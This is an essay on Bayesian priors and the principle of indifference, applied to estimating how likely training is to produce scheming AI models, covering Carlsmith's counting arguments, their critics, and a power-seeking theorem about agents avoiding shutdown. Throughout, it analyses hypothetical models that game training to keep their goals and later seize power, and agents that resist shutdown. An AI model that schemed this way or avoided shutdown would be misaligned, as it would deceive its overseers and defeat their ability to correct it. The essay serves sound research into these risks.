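*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, disputes the conclusion. The assumption about admissibility is hard to accept unless one already believes in indifference. An engineer who began with a 1% credence in scheming would take the same news as strong evidence of tails and lower their credence in heads to about 2%. That is a mistake only if 1% was the wrong prior. The argument would also give 1/2 to each of several incompatible hypotheses about the model if the auditor were equally ignorant about all of them.

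### Three rules and what they require

The principle of indifference assigns each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n* if the evidence doesn't distinguish them. For a continuous quantity, it assigns the same probability to intervals of equal length. Anyone who applies it must therefore choose a list of possibilities or a variable.

The principle has had successes. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen describes how the naturalist Buffon calculated the chance that a needle dropped onto a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart would cross a line. Buffon assumed that the needle's angle and distance from the nearest line were uniform and independent, and his answer of 1/π agrees closely with experiments. Jaynes gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who correctly predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density without data on how often molecules occupy particular positions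 or velocities. Van Fraassen replies that such successes depend on nature happening to fit the assumptions, and that nobody can establish this fit by thought alone.

Maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where we have some evidence. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence. Jaynes illustrated it in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962 with a die problem, which Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates. Someone has thrown a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would average about 3.5. To find the probabilities for the next throw, we maximise *H* subject to two constraints: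 the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected score is 4.5. The solution has the form

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\lambda i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{\lambda j}},\qquad \lambda\approx 0.37$$

which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

A die that landed only on 4 and 5, half the time each, would also average 4.5, but assuming this would rule out the other four faces for no reason. Maximum entropy needs a list of outcomes and at least one constraint to improve on indifference. With no constraint, or with an average of 3.5, it gives each face a probability of 1/6.

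The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule whose answer doesn't depend on how we express an unknown quantity. If a coin's probability of heads is θ, a uniform prior over θ is not uniform over θ². Jeffreys's prior is

$$p(\theta)\propto\sqrt{I(\theta)},\qquad I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta}\ln p(x\mid\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where *I* is the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data *x* would distinguish neighbouring values of θ. When we switch to another variable φ, *I* changes by a factor of (dθ/dφ)². Its square root therefore changes by |dθ/dφ|, which is exactly how a probability density must change. For one toss of a coin, *I* = 1/θ + 1/(1−θ) = 1/[θ(1−θ)], so

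$$p(\theta)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

Jeffreys's prior for a coin's probability of heads puts more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform prior does. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, it gives the next toss a (*k*+½)/(*n*+1) probability of heads, compared with (*k*+1)/(*n*+2) from a uniform prior. For a model that has failed none of 100 tests, the probability of failing the next is about 0.5% with Jeffreys's prior and 1% with the uniform one.

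Jeffreys's rule requires a statistical model that gives the probability of every possible result for each value of the unknown quantity. It also makes the prior depend on the design of the experiment. Suppose an AI model passes nine tests and fails the tenth. If the tester had planned to run ten tests, the rule gives a 13.6% probability of failure on the next test. If the tester had planned to stop at the first failure, it gives 9.5%. Many Bayesians object that the tester's plans should make no difference when the results are the same. According to van Fraassen, the statistician Philip Dawid concluded that the search for invariant priors yields a range of choices in some problems and no objection-free prior in others.

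### Chords and cubes

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about random chords of a circle. In its now standard form, it asks for the probability that a chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out three ways to apply indifference:

| What we treat as uniform | When the chord is long enough | Probability |
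|---|---|---|
| The chord's angle at one endpoint | It falls within the triangle's 60° angle, out of 180° | 1/3 |
| The distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre | It is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of the midpoint within the circle | It lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Van Fraassen offers a simpler example. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is no more than 1 cm. A uniform prior over edge length gives 1/2. But an edge of no more than 1 cm is the same as a face of no more than 1 cm², and the faces can be up to 4 cm², so a uniform prior over area gives 1/4. It is also the same as a volume of no more than 1 cm³, and the volumes can be up to 8 cm³, so a uniform prior over volume gives 1/8.

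A common reply is that these questions are incomplete until someone says what "random" means. Van Fraassen thinks this abandons the principle, because the principle was supposed to make up for missing information. If we must first learn which variable is uniform, we no longer need a rule for ignorance.

### Dividing up the possibilities for an AI

The prior that indifference gives to scheming also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If a model is classed only as a schemer or not, indifference assigns 1/2 to each. Carlsmith instead distinguishes four classes of trained model: those that pursue the goal that training rewards, those that pursue some other goal without gaming the training, those that seek reward for its own sake, and schemers. Indifference over these classes assigns 1/4 to schemers.

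We could also separate schemers that want power for themselves from those that want it for other AIs, or divide the models that have some other goal. The last column below shows the probability of scheming after evidence that is ten times more likely if the model is scheming than if it is not.

| Division | Prior on scheming | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Schemer or not | 50% | 91% |
| Carlsmith's four classes | 25% | 77% |
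| Four classes, with schemers split in two | 40% | 87% |
| Four classes, with "some other goal" split into ten | 8% | 45% |

None of these divisions adds any information about the model, yet the prior ranges from 8% to 50%. The principle of indifference gives different priors when we divide the same possibilities differently, a problem called partition dependence.

Some ways of dividing up the possibilities are plainly artificial. Huemer imagines an unknown playing card in someone's pocket. Treating the 52 cards as equally probable gives the four of clubs a probability of 1/52. Dividing the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "something else", and then the fours into "club" and "not a club", gives 1/6 instead, but few people would find that convincing. For AI models, we have no division as natural as the 52 cards. Carlsmith's classes are useful for comparing the ways training could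 turn out, but that doesn't make them equally probable.

Maximum entropy and equivocation have the same problem, because their results also depend on how the possibilities are divided into classes. Suppose researchers established that 80% of models game their training, either as schemers or to get reward for its own sake. With Carlsmith's four classes, maximum entropy divides the 80% equally and gives schemers 40%. If schemers are split into two classes, they get 53% in total. Or suppose audits showed that the chance of scheming was between 30% and 60%. Equivocation would give 50% with two classes and 30% with four.

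### Jaynes's symmetries

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, argues that there are only two strategies for resolving Bertrand's paradox. One is to say that Bertrand treated several different problems as one. The other, which Jaynes tried, is to show that there is one well-posed problem.

Jaynes proposed that we apply indifference to whole problems instead of to events. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, it can't depend on them. Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Rotational symmetry means that the probability density of a chord's midpoint depends only on its distance *r* from the centre. If the answer must also be the same for a smaller concentric circle, the density has the form

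$$f(r)=\frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

where *R* is the radius and *q* is some positive constant. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^*q*. This rules out Bertrand's answer of 1/3 because the endpoint method doesn't produce a density of this form. Finally, the same straws can cross a second, slightly displaced circle, and two observers studying the two circles should reach the same distribution. That forces *q* to be 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle until 128 had crossed it, and the chord lengths fitted the prediction very well.

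Drory argues that the experiment confirms less than it seems to, because the last step assumes that each chord comes from a long straw that exists independently of the circle. If chords arise in other ways, the same three symmetries take different mathematical forms, and Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from them. On this view, Jaynes's analysis correctly models tossing straws, but it doesn't show how to treat a chord of unknown origin.

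Symmetry solves some versions of the cube problem. If a quantity must be positive and the choice of unit is irrelevant, the natural prior is uniform over its logarithm. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is no more than 2 cm is then log 2/log 3, or 63%, whether we work with edge lengths or face areas. But van Fraassen reports Peter Milne's finding that this solution fails for a mixture of water and wine. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of the mixture, with at least 1 cc of each liquid. The probability that at least half is water is 27% if we apply the prior to water's share of the total, and 50% if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that he didn't know how to solve this kind of problem, and suggested that it might have too many symmetries for any answer to satisfy.

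His argument from symmetry to observed frequencies also relies on the tosser's lack of skill. Someone who can barely hit the circle can't produce different patterns on neighbouring circles. AI developers aim their training at particular behaviour, with some success, so there is less reason to expect their failures to be symmetrical.

### Explanatorily basic variables

Huemer's remedy is to apply indifference at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes, for example, are more basic than their effects, and parts more basic than wholes. Suppose someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, and turns a lamp on only if it is red. Applying indifference to "on" and "off" gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, but the marble's color determines the lamp's state, so the right answer is 1/3.

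Another of his cases is closer to questions about an AI's goals. An artificially created brain is in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 produce pain, 50,000 produce pleasure and the rest produce neither. The probability of pain should be 2.5%, the share of physical states that produce it, rather than the 1/3 that comes from treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely. He likewise treats a process's chance of producing an outcome as more basic than the outcomes, which leads to Laplace's rule and excludes the sceptic's refusal to learn.

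Huemer's defence of Laplace depends on the disputed view that chances explain events, and so aren't just summaries of the pattern of events. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances*, argues that people who hold this view can't both defer to chances and spread their credence evenly over every possibility. Suppose we toss a coin once, and its chance of heads is either 10% or 90%. There are four combinations of chance and result. If we give each a credence of 1/4, then our credence in heads, given that its chance is 90%, is 1/2. This violates the Principal Principle, which requires that credence to be 90%.

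Huemer avoids the conflict by spreading credence evenly over the chances alone and deriving the credences in the results from them. Gallow also considers spreading credence evenly over the results, without mentioning chances. For repeated tests, that would bring back the sceptic's prior.

Huemer acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that we often don't know which level is most basic. He suggests using the most basic level we are aware of and revising our credences if we discover a deeper one. But the answer can change even without such a discovery. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 probability of a second pass after one pass. When Huemer first divides the possibilities into deterministic and indeterministic laws and gives each a probability of 1/2, the figure rises to 5/6. He finds that "scarcely believable" and considers further divisions that would lower it.

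The cube factory raises a similar problem. If a machine cuts each cube to a randomly set length, we should treat length as uniform, but if it pours a random volume of molten iron, we should treat volume as uniform. To apply Huemer's principle, we have to find out which kind of machine the factory has, but the original problem was what to believe when we don't know.

### Evidential symmetry and caution about error

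In 2010 Roger White, whose defence of uniqueness came up in connection with personal priors, argued that the paradoxes don't refute indifference. His reasoning can be applied to the cubes. Suppose our evidence supports an edge of 0–1 cm exactly as well as one of 1–2 cm, and also gives equal support to face areas of 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 cm². An edge of 0–1 cm means an area of 0–1 cm², and an edge of 1–2 cm means an area of 1–4 cm². Areas of 1–2 and 1–4 cm² would then each have the same support as an area of 0–1 cm². So the evidence would support "between 1 and 2" exactly as well as "between 1 and 4", which is absurd. The argument uses no probabilities, so White blames our judgements about which possibilities the evidence supports equally.

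This saves the principle but makes it much harder to use, because we can't tell from the argument which judgement was wrong. Christopher Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. Critics also deny that ignorance always leaves the possibilities equally well supported. If the evidence for and against scheming were exactly balanced, one slightly suspicious answer from the model should make scheming the better supported side. Many people would still be unable to say which side was better supported, which suggests that they found the two sides hard to compare, not equal.

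In *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew tries to derive the rule from the aim of having accurate credences. The argument requires a person without evidence to minimize their worst possible inaccuracy. Measured as squared distance from the truth, the inaccuracy of the engineer's 1% credence in scheming is 0.98 if the model turns out to be a schemer. A credence of 50% has an inaccuracy of 0.25 either way, and any other credence is less accurate than that in one of the two cases.

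*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) emphasises that the result depends on the decision rule. Pettigrew uses Maximin, which judges each option only by its worst outcome, and a person who also cares about other outcomes need not choose 50%. Maximin here guards against inaccuracy rather than harm, so the score treats a false alarm and an equally confident failure to spot a schemer as equally bad. The reasoning also doesn't determine how to divide the possibilities, since with Carlsmith's four classes it gives each 1/4.

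In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objects that credences based on Pettigrew's version of indifference prevent learning from experience. If someone gives equal credence to every sequence of passes and failures, a thousand passes won't change their credence that the next result will be a pass. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) no longer requires uniform priors but still permits them, and accepts that this makes inductive scepticism permissible. Without the requirement, two people with the same evidence could again start from different priors, which objective Bayesians wanted the argument to rule out.

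### What a forecaster would need to know about an AI's goals

A forecaster applying indifference to an AI's goals would need a list of the goals that training could produce and a reason to treat them as equally well supported. It isn't obvious whether "being helpful" is one item on that list or thousands. Maximum entropy would require the same list, plus a constraint such as the share of models whose goals extend beyond the period that training rewards. Jeffreys's rule would require the probability of every test result under each hypothesis. If the model is a schemer, those probabilities depend on its goals and whether it believes it is being observed.

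To use Jaynes's method, the forecaster would have to know which changes to the problem make no difference. Swapping two goals does make a difference if developers trained the model towards one of them. Huemer's principle would require an account of how training produces goals. A model's goals presumably depend on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which depend on the training data, the training method and the model's random starting weights.

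Part of that account is available, because developers draw the starting weights from a distribution they choose, and the Principal Principle therefore determines what credences to have about them. If researchers could follow the process from those weights to the finished model's goals, they could calculate the probability of scheming without using indifference. Nobody can do this for a large model, so indifference would have to cover the part of the process that researchers don't understand, and the result would again depend on how they described that part.

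## Counting possible goals to estimate deception

Nobody can yet calculate which goals a training process will produce, so some people who expect scheming count possible goals instead. In a counting argument, one infers that an outcome probably has a property because most possible outcomes have it. For example, most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose. Carlsmith thinks most of the other arguments for expecting schemers, including the ones he finds most convincing, rely on some version of this inference.

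### The strict argument

Developers train large models by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in many small steps so that it scores better on the training tasks. Carlsmith imagines that they reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the stretch of activity that training rewards. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. It has to want gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
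2. A schemer can score highly with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. It could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, and it would collect coins now in order to gain power later.
3. So more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, gradient descent will probably produce a schemer.

Premise 2 is true only if scheming is a good strategy. On the usual account, performing well prevents training from changing the model's goals, so the model keeps them until it has a chance to act on them. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, because training might keep changing a model's goals even after the model starts gaming it. The word "more" in step 3 is also imprecise, because there are infinitely many possible goals. The claim has to be that schemers take up a larger share under some measure.

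Even if most possible goals are bad for people, it doesn't follow that an AI will probably have a bad one, because developers can select for good ones. Factories build cars, for example, even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The argument about schemers is less crude because it covers only models that score highly in training, which accounts for some selection.

Carlsmith calls the direct move from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't accept it. We could justify the move by assuming that gradient descent is equally likely to produce any high-scoring model. But schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which models gradient descent produces, such as how much they reason before they act. Alternatively, we could accept that gradient descent is more likely to produce some models than others and, since we don't know which, treat each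 model as equally likely to be the most probable one. This applies the principle of indifference again, so the result depends on how we divide the possibilities.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Bob, who eats out in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or 91%, if we treat each restaurant as equally likely, but 50% if we treat the two cuisines as equally likely. Bob may well choose a cuisine first, in which case the number of restaurants serving it matters much less.

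Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal, and each training step can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps that favour the non-schemer would cancel the ratio, and ten more would make the non-schemer about a thousand times as likely as a schemer. Carlsmith's rough understanding is that training a model with over a trillion weights might take more than a million steps. He made up the 2¹⁰⁰ figure, and the example works only if training favours non-schemers. If schemers and other models score equally well, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so training would leave the odds unchanged.

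### The hazy argument and the 25% estimate

The version that does influence Carlsmith is one he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy. So unless someone has a strong account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight, though the count doesn't determine its probability. By contrast, Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model games its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar goal, while a great many goals could lead to scheming.

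He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal. He also wonders whether it appeals to him mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

We can make the estimate more definite by splitting our credence between two views of training. Suppose someone is 20% confident that gradient descent picks roughly at random among high-scoring models, in which case it would almost certainly produce a schemer. They are 80% confident that it favours whole classes of model, but they don't know which, so they give each of Carlsmith's four classes a probability of 1/4. Their credence in scheming is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. The number of schemer-like goals affects only the first term. The 20/80 split and the 1/4 are still judgements, though, and the 1/4 would change if we divided models into classes differently.

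Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming applies only to a coherently goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human-level. He assumes the model is pre-trained on large amounts of data, then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Indifference over his four classes also gives 25%, but he didn't reach his estimate that way. He thinks developers might reduce the risk by using shorter tasks or training more intensively against bad behaviour before the model understands its situation. He expects the risk to be higher for more powerful models.

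People sometimes quote the 25% without its conditions. If someone thought this kind of training had a 60% chance of producing a model that met the description, and that other models couldn't scheme, their overall probability would be 15%.

### The parody about overfitting

In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer Carlsmith with a parody. A neural network that generalises to new data must map inputs to outputs in a fairly specific way, whereas one that overfits, matching its training examples but failing on new ones, can do almost anything with the new ones. By the parody's reasoning, more of the possible networks overfit, so gradient descent should produce one that does.

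They work this out for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.10\times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training set, which comes from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), has 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those still leaves

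$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions that fit the training data perfectly. Outside the training set, a typical one gets only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining problems right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions with better than 50% accuracy on unseen problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Working with logarithms puts it at roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

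The parody's second false prediction is that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions are bad. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better and, with suitable training settings, never worse.

Real networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on a separate test. In one experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on the test, but some nearby networks that also fitted the training data scored below 53%.

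So a uniform prior over functions is a very poor guide to what training produces, partly because it makes the answer to each problem independent of the others, so that 992 correct sums are no evidence about the next one. Huemer's sceptic, who gave every sequence of passes and failures the same probability, could not learn for the same reason. Any system that learns from examples has to depart from this prior.

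The parody is less effective against other ways of counting. In the comments on the AI Optimists essay, defenders of counting arguments reply that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights. Suppose 1,000 settings fit the training data, of which 900 add correctly and the other 100 each get new problems wrong in a different way. Addition is then one of 101 functions, or about 1%, but it accounts for 90% of the settings. Counting settings can therefore explain why networks generalise. But it doesn't give a probability of scheming, because nobody knows what share of a large model's high-scoring settings would produce schemers.

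Another commenter doubts that counting possibilities is useful when they have unequal weights. Counting works for lottery tickets because each has the same chance of winning. But almost every guess about a coin's bias is wrong, and after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6.

### How far the parody should move a prior

Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before seeing the results. Someone who knew the philosophical objections to indifference, but nothing about neural networks, shouldn't have been very surprised if networks had overfitted. Reasoning under ignorance often gives substantial probability to things that turn out false, and that doesn't make it worthless.

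Carlsmith extended the example of Bob to a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, so Chinese food deserves a high probability. We then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although his options included 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting those options would have wrongly favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our view of where Bob ate. It would matter more if golfing revealed a preference that also affected his choice of food. To use overfitting as similar evidence about scheming, critics would have to name a property that gradient descent favours and schemers lack. Behaving consistently in training and testing isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

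Carlsmith also asked what should replace indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, a probability near 1/1,000 for any particular resident seems sensible. One answer is that a real detective would do better by using what is known about who commits murders. Equal credences make some sense here because an investigation is concerned with individual people. Goals have no such natural unit, which is a good reason to distrust precise counts of them, but this leaves open what probability to use instead.

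In the earlier illustration, the person's 40% credence in scheming would fall to 25% if the success of neural networks completely refuted the view that gradient descent picks at random. It should fall less than that if gradient descent could be selective about functions while still being nearly random about goals.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Going from 25% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by 333. Discrediting an argument for scheming can't justify that reduction alone, unless the argument was the only reason for a probability above 0.1%. They think it nearly was, and they add some evidence that the inductive biases of training (whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well) make schemers less likely. Most of the reduction would have to come from that evidence or from a low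 starting prior, and they don't defend a particular prior.

Another reply is that engineers had already solved overfitting by the time Belrose and Pope wrote. Early networks presumably did overfit until people found methods to avoid it, and nobody has yet found such methods for scheming. This reply may understate how readily networks generalise, given the results on wider networks. But scheming is harder to detect than overfitting, which does favour the pessimists. Engineers could detect overfitting by holding back some of the data, and could change their methods until the results on that data improved, whereas a capable schemer would do well on the held-back data too.

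### Whether an AI has goals to count

The parody counts functions, which describe behaviour, while the argument for scheming counts goals. The argument could survive the parody because of this difference. Huemer would apply indifference only to explanatorily basic variables, so if goals explain behaviour, we might be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over functions. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle, but they argue that goals wouldn't qualify as explanatorily basic anyway.

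They call the opposing view goal realism. It fits a picture of AI in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. On their own view, goal reductionism, an AI learns habits that different situations trigger. The behaviour comes first, and people may then describe the AI as having a goal if that neatly summarises what it does.

One of their arguments is that an engine that could serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to store information that is useless for the model's actual goals and couldn't take shortcuts suited to its usual tasks. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from separate, reusable parts.

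They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be what the system as a whole pursues. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate possible operation plans, scores each for its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers an enormous number of plans, it will find ones that fool the scorer, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

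Their third argument draws on an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He observed that a frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small black dots catch the same number of flies if the dots are usually flies, so natural selection can't favor one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think he was wrong to assume that the frog has one precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved suitably in the situations they were likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training an AI.

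In defence of goals, Carlsmith points out that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there. The buyer represents both the goal and how the flight will achieve it, and these representations help explain the purchase. An AI that planned in the same way would have goals in a fairly strong sense. Developers also have reason to build systems that pursue objectives over long periods, since they would be useful. The hospital example doesn't rule out such goals, because its scorer learned from past medical plans and nobody trained the whole system to achieve results in the world.

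Some of this disagreement is about the conditions on Carlsmith's 25% estimate, which applies only to models that are coherently goal-directed. Someone who doubts that training will produce such models could accept the estimate and still think scheming unlikely. Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense.

Goal reductionism doesn't by itself make scheming improbable either. An honest model and a schemer could behave identically throughout training and differ only when they had a real chance to seize power. A reductionist can recognise this difference because it is a difference in behaviour, but must still estimate which behaviour training will produce. Belrose and Pope accept that it is a major open question how learned patterns carry over to unfamiliar situations.

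Goal realism would not be enough to justify counting goals either. Even if goals explain behaviour, a model's weights and training explain its goals, so Huemer's principle would apply indifference to the weights and training rather than to the goals.

### The 2026 exchange

In May 2026 another critic restated the objection using Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is long depends on the method used to choose it. The critic compares describing an AI by its goals to drawing the globe on a flat map. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and a description can similarly make a class of AI systems look much larger or smaller than it should. The critic is less dismissive of counting than Belrose and Pope, and accepts that it provides some evidence, but gives that evidence less weight the further the count is from how developers actually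 train AI.

A defender of counting answered that the choice of description hardly matters, because goals friendly to people make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description. They would be common only if someone built a lot of very specific information into the probability distribution.

As the critic noted, this argument as stated is itself a counting argument. It infers that friendly goals are probably rare under the right description because they are rare under most descriptions. But "most" depends on how we measure the space of descriptions, and there are also many ways to do that.

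The defender could avoid the regress by claiming that friendly goals are rare under every reasonable description, so that nobody has to weigh the descriptions against each other. A participant in the earlier discussion of the AI Optimists essay makes a similar claim about all measures that seem reasonable or that we can define reasonably well. The dispute is then about which measures are reasonable. Companies train their models on huge amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, so the distribution over models they might produce already contains a great deal of specific information about people, and it would be odd to choose a measure that leaves this information out.

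The critic gave a parallel from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among such animals because evolution often selected for them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably favours AI systems that don't kill us, and we can't learn this from the share of harmless systems among all possible ones.

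The count contributes little to the defender's own illustrative estimate, which starts with a 1 in 10^9999 chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly. After pre-training, the estimate covers an enormous range but averages about 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. The final number is almost entirely a judgement about what training does. The defender agreed that the estimate depends mostly on this judgement, and maintained only that counting provides some information.

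### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises their prediction about superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques. In the book's online supplement, they write that an AI would pursue things other than what it was trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training." They also argue in the book that an AI that spared us would still change us drastically, much as people turned wolves into dogs, because we wouldn't be its favourite among all the things it could create.

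In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. But evolution doesn't draw proteins at random. It modifies ones that already work, and working proteins tend to be similar. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so getting one from the other is much easier than making either from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and use data that comes mostly from people, so they aren't drawing from the space of all possible minds.

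Gyges traces the mistake to Yudkowsky's earlier writing, which emphasised that a mind described in a million bits could take 2^1,000,000 forms. A number that large is a good reason to think dangerous minds are possible, but it makes them probable only if something like a random draw selects among all the possible minds. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, and doesn't claim that AI is safe.

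The comparison with creationism is a stronger objection to claims about all possible minds than to the supplement's answer. The phrase "many ways to perform well in training" already allows for selection, as Carlsmith's version does. Yudkowsky and Soares can also draw an example from biology. Natural selection was powerful enough to produce human beings, yet few people want above all to spread their genes.

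Experiments can test the supplement's answer in simple systems. A commenter on the AI Optimists essay cites work by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin, so there was more than one way to perform well. But moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The AI learned none of the countless strange goals that would also have fitted the new episodes.

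Another commenter replies that this AI was far too simple to scheme. A system that could scheme would have a reason to collect the coin wherever the developers put it, whatever its real goal was, so moving the coin would rule out very few goals.

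## Random goals and the probability of power-seeking

If most goals would lead an AI to behave in some of the same ways, we could predict some of its behaviour without knowing which goals training would give it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things would help an agent achieve "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, added power.

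Bostrom also held that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he combined the two ideas to suggest that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might interfere.

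Bostrom's thesis is about "a wide range of goals", and it gives no probability until someone chooses a prior on the AI's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves that whenever two options have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor the first option and infinitely many favor the second. For example, an AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by its own standards if it stopped to hoard resources. We can't find out which desires are more common by counting them, because there are infinitely many of both kinds. We need a measure, which gives each set of goals a size, with all the goals together having a size of 1. A measure over the goals an AI might have is a prior on its goals.

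### Reordering the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the thesis as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes reward over time. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave.

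The definition of what is true for "most" reward functions uses orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by reassigning its numbers to the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every reward function's orbit, at least as many members favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. It can shut down, which puts it in state S forever, or stay on, in which case it can settle in either state A or state B. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the orbit has six members:

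| Reward in S | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, or two thirds. Any three different numbers would give the same result. If the agent could settle in *n* states by staying on, the share would be *n*/(*n*+1).

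The proof exchanges the rewards of S and A in each row where shutting down is best. Staying on is then best, and each shutdown row turns into a different stay-on row, so shutting down can't be best in more than half the orbit. The general theorem uses the same idea. If the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action tends to be optimal.

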